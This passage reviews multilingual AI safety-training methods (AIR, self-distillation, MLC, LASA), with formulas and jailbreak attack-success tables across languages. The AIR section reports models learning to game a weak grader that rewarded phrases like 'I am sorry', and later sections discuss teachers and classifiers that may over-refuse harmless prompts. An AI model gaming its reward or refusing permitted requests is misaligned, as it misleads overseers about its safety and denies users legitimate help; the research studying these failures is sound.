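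## Do explicit invariance or consistency penalties beat pooled training?

A clean test would require training a model twice on the same prompts, once with a penalty for differences between languages and once without. Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) comes closest to testing IRM's ideas on safety in this way, but its environments are prompt formats, not languages. The studies below that train across languages use penalties or signals of their own design rather than IRM, V-REx or group DRO.

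### How equalizing losses can hurt English

Wang and colleagues (not the team that compared refusal directions in 14 languages) presented AIR at ICML 2026. They started from V-REx, which can close a gap in loss between environments by raising the loss in the better one.

Suppose the environments are English, with the lower loss *R*ₐ, and Swahili, with the higher loss *R*ₒ. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so V-REx minimizes

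$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2$$

Its gradient is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_a+\tfrac12\big[1+\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_o$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which normally lowers both losses. But if λ is greater than 1/(*R*ₒ − *R*ₐ), the first bracket is negative, and raising the English loss lowers the objective. For example, with invented losses of 0.2 in English and 1.0 in Swahili, and λ = 5, the objective is 1.40. If the English loss rises to 0.8 and the Swahili loss stays the same, the objective falls to 0.95, even though the model has only become worse.

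Wang and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, some change to the parameters always lowers the objective while raising the better loss, unless the two gradients lie along the same line. The proof does not show that training will make such a change. In the invented example, if the two gradients are equally long, a small training step raises the English loss only when their cosine similarity is below 0.6. Above 0.6, changes that improve Swahili also improve English enough to make up for the penalty.

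AIR replaces the penalty with one that treats the better environment as an anchor:

$$\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\lambda\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient operator sg[·] tells the training program to treat the current value of *R*ₐ as a constant. The gradient becomes

$$\tfrac12\nabla R_a+\big[\tfrac12+2\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big]\nabla R_o$$

The multiplier on the anchor is now always ½, so the penalty never rewards a worse anchor. The anchor may still get worse indirectly, because both environments share parameters and an update that helps one can harm the other.

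If the other environment has a much lower loss than the anchor, the penalty turns that environment's multiplier negative, and training worsens the model's performance there. Wang and colleagues want this effect because a suspiciously good score on open-ended answers may mean that the model has learned to fool the judge.

### Testing the anchor on prompt formats

Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics together. Each safety request came in several versions. A simple rule could check answers to the anchor versions, such as multiple-choice questions. The open versions wrapped the request in common jailbreak templates, wordings designed to get around refusal, and a language model judged the answers.

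They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and a reward function scores them. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\text{mean reward for the prompt}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Because every method saw the same groups of prompts, GRPO on its own serves as pooled training here. The table gives the safety results. Group accuracy counts a request as correct only if the model handles every version of it correctly. The new prompts came from different prompt-writing models and procedures.

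| Method | Group accuracy, familiar kinds of prompt | Group accuracy, new kinds | Accuracy on single prompts, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% | 13.73% | 73.04% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40% | 8.82% | 62.25% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.62% | 60.78% | 88.24% |

The percentages for new prompts match 14 of 102 groups with no penalty, 9 with V-REx and 62 with the anchor, so V-REx lost only five groups while the anchor gained 48. The loss from V-REx was much larger on familiar prompts, but its 35.40% there may be an average or an error, because it doesn't match a whole number of groups out of the 104 that the other results imply.

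The mathematics results partly support the explanation. A rule can check the answers to most versions of a mathematics problem, so there should be less of a gap for V-REx to close by making the anchors worse. V-REx lowered group accuracy on familiar problems only from 64.60% to 60.71%. But AIR raised group accuracy on new mathematics problems from 40.71% to 61.06%. Unreliable rewards can hardly have been the main obstacle there, so some of AIR's effect must come from something other than protecting the anchor. With GSPO, a related training method, AIR lowered group accuracy on new problems from 54.87% to 51.33%.

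In another experiment, more relevant to the problem of weak graders, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended answers with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". Both the model trained with GRPO alone and the one trained with AIR learned to earn this reward, but a stricter judge rated only the AIR model as having become safer. A developer whose grader is weak in Swahili might face a similar problem.

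The symmetric penalty has an older history in preference training. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, did not define the groups in advance. A classifier learned to split the model's answers into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. The model then maximized

$$\text{average reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{average reward in each group})$$

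Zheng and colleagues alternated the two steps, so the groups changed as the model did. Their method also let the model move further from its starting point on the harder group. They report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning for a general assistant and for summarization. With multilingual data, such a classifier might separate well-served from badly served languages without language labels. But the penalty would still let the model close the gap by getting worse in the well-served languages.

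### English as the anchor

The algebra does not depend on what the environments are, so translations of a request can replace its different formats. English is a good anchor in many models because it usually has the most safety data and the most reliable graders.

The anchors in the AIR experiment, however, were trustworthy because a rule can check a multiple-choice answer. An open-ended refusal in English still needs a judge, which a model can learn to fool. English is also not always the safest language, as Koyejo's team found, so an English anchor would pull safer languages down toward it. A penalty that applied only when a language was less safe than English would avoid this. A developer could also use multiple-choice questions in each language as the anchor for open-ended prompts in that language, so the Swahili anchors, for example, would not need a judge.

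Rewards also have to be compared fairly across languages. If a judge often misses indirect refusals in Farsi, the model will seem to do worse in that language, and the penalty will push it to refuse more bluntly or more often.

Unseen languages pose a further difficulty because the penalty acts only on environments in the training data. The AIR experiment tested prompts with unfamiliar wording, but not in an unfamiliar language. Wang and colleagues found that versions of the same request moved closer together inside the model, with an average distance from their centre of 71.54 instead of 86.47. It is unknown whether anything similar would happen with Swahili prompts if the training data included no Swahili.

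### Self-distillation and six unseen languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it receives a prompt in, for example, Bengali, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. As the student, it receives only the Bengali prompt. Training makes the student's predictions resemble the teacher's by minimizing

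$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}w_t\,D\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,x^{*},c,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *x* is the Bengali prompt, *x*\* is the English one, *c* is the instruction, and *y* is an answer of *L* word fragments. *p*_S and *p*_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each next fragment, and the divergence *D* between them is zero when they agree. The weight *w*ₜ is larger where the teacher strongly favours one fragment and the student gives it a low probability, which tends to happen at the words that determine whether the answer is a refusal. The student writes the answers used for this comparison in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes them in the off-policy version.

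Like AIR, this method trains toward a fixed teacher. It compares individual answers, whereas V-REx compares average losses. If a model failed on ten English requests and ten different Bengali ones, its average losses in the two languages could be equal, and the V-REx penalty would then be zero.

The experiments trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts from XSafety, a dataset in ten languages. The tests added Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The table shows the average ASR on MultiJail, in percent, across these six unseen languages.

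| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | MPO | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.0 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 35.2 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 2.5 |

The comparison between DPO and MPO is the most direct evidence on consistency penalties. MPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, widens the model's preference for safe over unsafe answers in each language until it matches the preference in a dominant language, usually English. Both methods used the same pairs of answers. Their averages in the unseen languages differed by about 0.2 percentage points or less in three of the four models, and MPO was clearly better only in the fourth, Qwen3. MPO did better on a second benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had a lower ASR than DPO across all ten languages in three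 of the four models.

Self-distillation had the lowest ASR in every row, but the comparison with pooled training is less even because SFT and DPO learned from answers written by GPT-4o, while self-distillation used the model's own. SFT also reduced Llama 3's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.17% to 17.65%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy was 41.53% after DPO and 48.16% after on-policy self-distillation.

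Most of the advantage of on-policy self-distillation over SFT and DPO in Llama 3 comes from Swahili. The attack success rate in Swahili was 69.52% before training, 50.79% after SFT, 53.33% after DPO and 4.13% after self-distillation. In the other five unseen languages, SFT and DPO both averaged 3.6%, and self-distillation averaged 2.2%. Ordinary training with SFT or DPO was nearly as good as self-distillation except in Swahili, where the model was weakest.

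Self-distillation takes longer per pass through the data, so the researchers also trained with each method for 30 minutes on one processor. Llama 3's average ASR across all ten languages was then 2.69% with self-distillation and 11.09% with DPO.

What the teacher receives matters a great deal. The table shows Llama 3 after on-policy training with different teachers.

| Extra information for the teacher | Average ASR, ten languages | Knowledge test |
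|---|---|---|
| A correct refusal | 11.55% | 18.58% |
| English prompt only | 6.98% | 30.31% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 8.00% | 34.56% |
| English prompt and instruction | 2.03% | 48.16% |

All four runs train the student to match the teacher in the same way, so matching alone does not explain the gain. The method works best when the teacher can use the model's own ability to reason about the request in English, which supports the view that safety training draws on connections from pretraining. English is not essential, since a Chinese prompt and instruction gave Qwen3 an average ASR of 11.79%, compared with 10.04% for English.

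The researchers also tried updating the teacher with the student's parameters. When each update moved Qwen3's teacher 5% of the way toward the student, ASR rose to 35.49%, above the 21.68% before training. A 1% update gave mixed results, slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF and worse on MultiJail. These results separately support keeping the reference fixed, as AIR does.

### Unusable answers in Swahili

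The study counts an answer as a successful attack if it is unsafe, irrelevant or not a natural sentence. By this measure, Qwen3's results in Swahili look much worse than Llama's. Off-policy self-distillation lowered Qwen3's ASR only from 94.92% to 63.81%. Unsafe answers make up only 6.67 percentage points of the 63.81%, and irrelevant or unnatural answers make up the other 57.14.

The model writes poor Swahili. In one example, the trained model recognized in its English reasoning that a request involved sexual exploitation, then produced an incoherent Swahili answer. The untrained model misread the same request as a question about wedding costs, and its answer repeated one phrase over and over. Training seems to have helped the model understand the request, but not write a coherent refusal in Swahili.

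The breakdown covers only the two self-distilled versions of each model, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 94.92% came from fewer harmful answers and how much from fewer broken ones. After training, about 16% of Qwen3's usable answers in Swahili were unsafe.

The choice of judge also changes some rankings. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3's average ASR was 1.78% after on-policy self-distillation and 6.44% after rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy data. When GPT-5.5 graded the same answers, the rates were 1.67% and 1.41%, which put rDPO ahead. However, rDPO also cut the model's score on the knowledge test by more than half.

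These safety results come from tests on harmful prompts. The paper acknowledges that its teacher may over-refuse. If it does, a student trained to match it would learn to over-refuse too, and tests of knowledge and mathematics would not detect this.

### Aligning translations of one prompt

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty called multilingual consistency (MLC) to ordinary safety training. The penalty acts on the model's internal representations of prompts and needs translated prompts but no translated answers.

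For each prompt, the method takes the activations at the last word fragment in each of *m* languages. A linear layer, trained along with the model, turns them into shorter vectors, which the method scales to length 1 and places side by side in a matrix. The singular values σ₁, …, σ_m of this matrix, in decreasing order, show how the vectors are spread over different directions. If they all lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The penalty for one prompt is

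$$-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where τ sets how sharply it reacts. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity *c*, the singular values are √(1+|*c*|) and √(1−|*c*|). If τ is 1, the penalty is 0.69 for perpendicular vectors, 0.47 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.22 for parallel ones. Vectors that point in opposite directions also get 0.22, though training is unlikely to produce them if translations start out fairly similar.

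Bu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the penalty in ten languages. The table shows the safety rate, the percentage of answers that are safe.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO with MLC | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma 2 9B, DPO | Gemma 2 9B, DPO with MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.33 | 99.44 | 99.44 | 95.56 | 95.00 | 98.33 |
| Bengali | 53.33 | 70.56 | 95.00 | 92.22 | 91.98 | 95.56 |
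| Swahili | 6.11 | 7.22 | 92.78 | 94.44 | 90.91 | 95.56 |
| Pashto | 21.11 | 30.00 | 91.11 | 41.11 | 48.66 | 95.00 |
| Kurdish | 12.22 | 17.22 | 97.22 | 18.89 | 16.58 | 95.00 |

The weakest languages made large gains, and performance in English did not drop. The objection to V-REx does not apply to this penalty, although it treats all languages alike. The penalty equalizes representations rather than losses, and the DPO loss still helps prevent a decline in the language of the example answers.

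The penalty used prompts in all ten languages, while the DPO loss needed answers in only one. The MLC model therefore saw prompts in Swahili and Kurdish that plain DPO did not, so the penalty and the training data changed together, as the number of languages and the amount of data did in the RefusEU experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues. A fairer baseline would apply DPO to translated prompts and answers in all ten languages. Results in these languages also show domain adaptation rather than domain generalization, though Bu and colleagues report improvements in unseen languages too.

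The same experiment shows why consistency is a poor goal by itself. SDRRL, an older form of self-distillation, made Qwen2.5 about equally safe in most of the ten languages but lowered its safety rate in English from 93.33% to 57.22%. MPO lowered the English rate to 81.11% and left the Swahili rate at 4.44%. MPO averaged 65.50% over the ten languages, slightly below plain DPO's 66.44%.

MLC compares a prompt only with its own translations, whereas some other methods make the whole distribution of representations the same in every language. The impossibility theorem for translation shows that matching whole distributions can force errors when harmful prompts are more common in one language than in another. With MLC, a harmless Swahili prompt stays close to its harmless English version, however common harmful prompts are in either language.

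Pairing does not solve the problems of local harms or of misleading cues that survive translation. Because MLC never compares different prompts, the linear layer could satisfy the penalty by giving every prompt, harmful or not, the same direction. The large changes in behaviour suggest that this did not happen, though the model may simply refuse more.

### Using a shared layer without a penalty

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer of the model where languages were already close together, rather than trying to push them together. They used silhouette scores to measure how tightly prompts clustered by meaning and by language at each layer, then chose the layer where the score for meaning most exceeded the score for language. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Near the input and the output, prompts grouped mainly by language.

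With the model frozen, they trained a small classifier on that layer to recognize harmful prompts in English, Chinese and Korean. They then trained the model to use the classifier's signal. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system inserts an instruction to refuse in the user's language. The model was trained with KTO, a method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, so the natural baseline is KTO without the classifier. This training included no Swahili or Bengali. The figures are ASRs in percent.

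| Model and language | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, KTO | MultiJail, LASA | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, KTO | HarmBench, LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 | 58 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1, Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 56 | 57 | 13 | 86 | 73 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 | 52 | 28 | 16 |

In Llama, LASA did slightly worse than KTO on the Bengali version of HarmBench. Overall, LASA helped most in Swahili, but the Swahili figures are the least certain. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's grading by hand, it was right for 96.5% of all answers but only 80% of Swahili ones. Qwen2.5's starting ASR of 56% in Swahili is far below the 99% in the self-distillation study, probably because Yang and colleagues did not count unusable answers.

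With the classifier on Llama's last layer, the average ASR over both benchmarks and all ten languages was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone, but with the classifier on the chosen layer it was 2.8%. Replacing KTO with SFT or another preference method changed the average by little more than a percentage point, so the shared layer seems to matter more than the training objective.

Their experiments also repeat the comparison between MPO and DPO, training both on the same three languages. In Qwen2.5, MPO and DPO had average ASRs of 8.1% and 8.2% on MultiJail, and 14.7% and 14.5% on HarmBench. In Llama, MPO did somewhat better, but the paper gives two different sets of results for DPO. For Swahili on MultiJail, for example, it gives both 19% and 29%.

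Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier became more accurate in Swahili as the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test rose, with diminishing returns. A curve with three adjustable constants fits this pattern very closely, but it was fitted to only a few models. The pattern is consistent with the view that transfer depends on pretraining, and it implies that LASA will do little for a language the model barely understands.

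LASA also does worse when a prompt only hints at harm. On requests partly rewritten in emoji, its ASR was 3% when the emoji closely matched the original words and 11% when they did not. In the second case, SFT had an ASR of 10% and ORPO, another ordinary preference method, had 4%. Harmless prompts that look harmful may be just as difficult. Balani and Panda's classifiers were much less accurate on such prompts in Swahili than in English, and in LASA a false alarm leads directly to an instruction to refuse.
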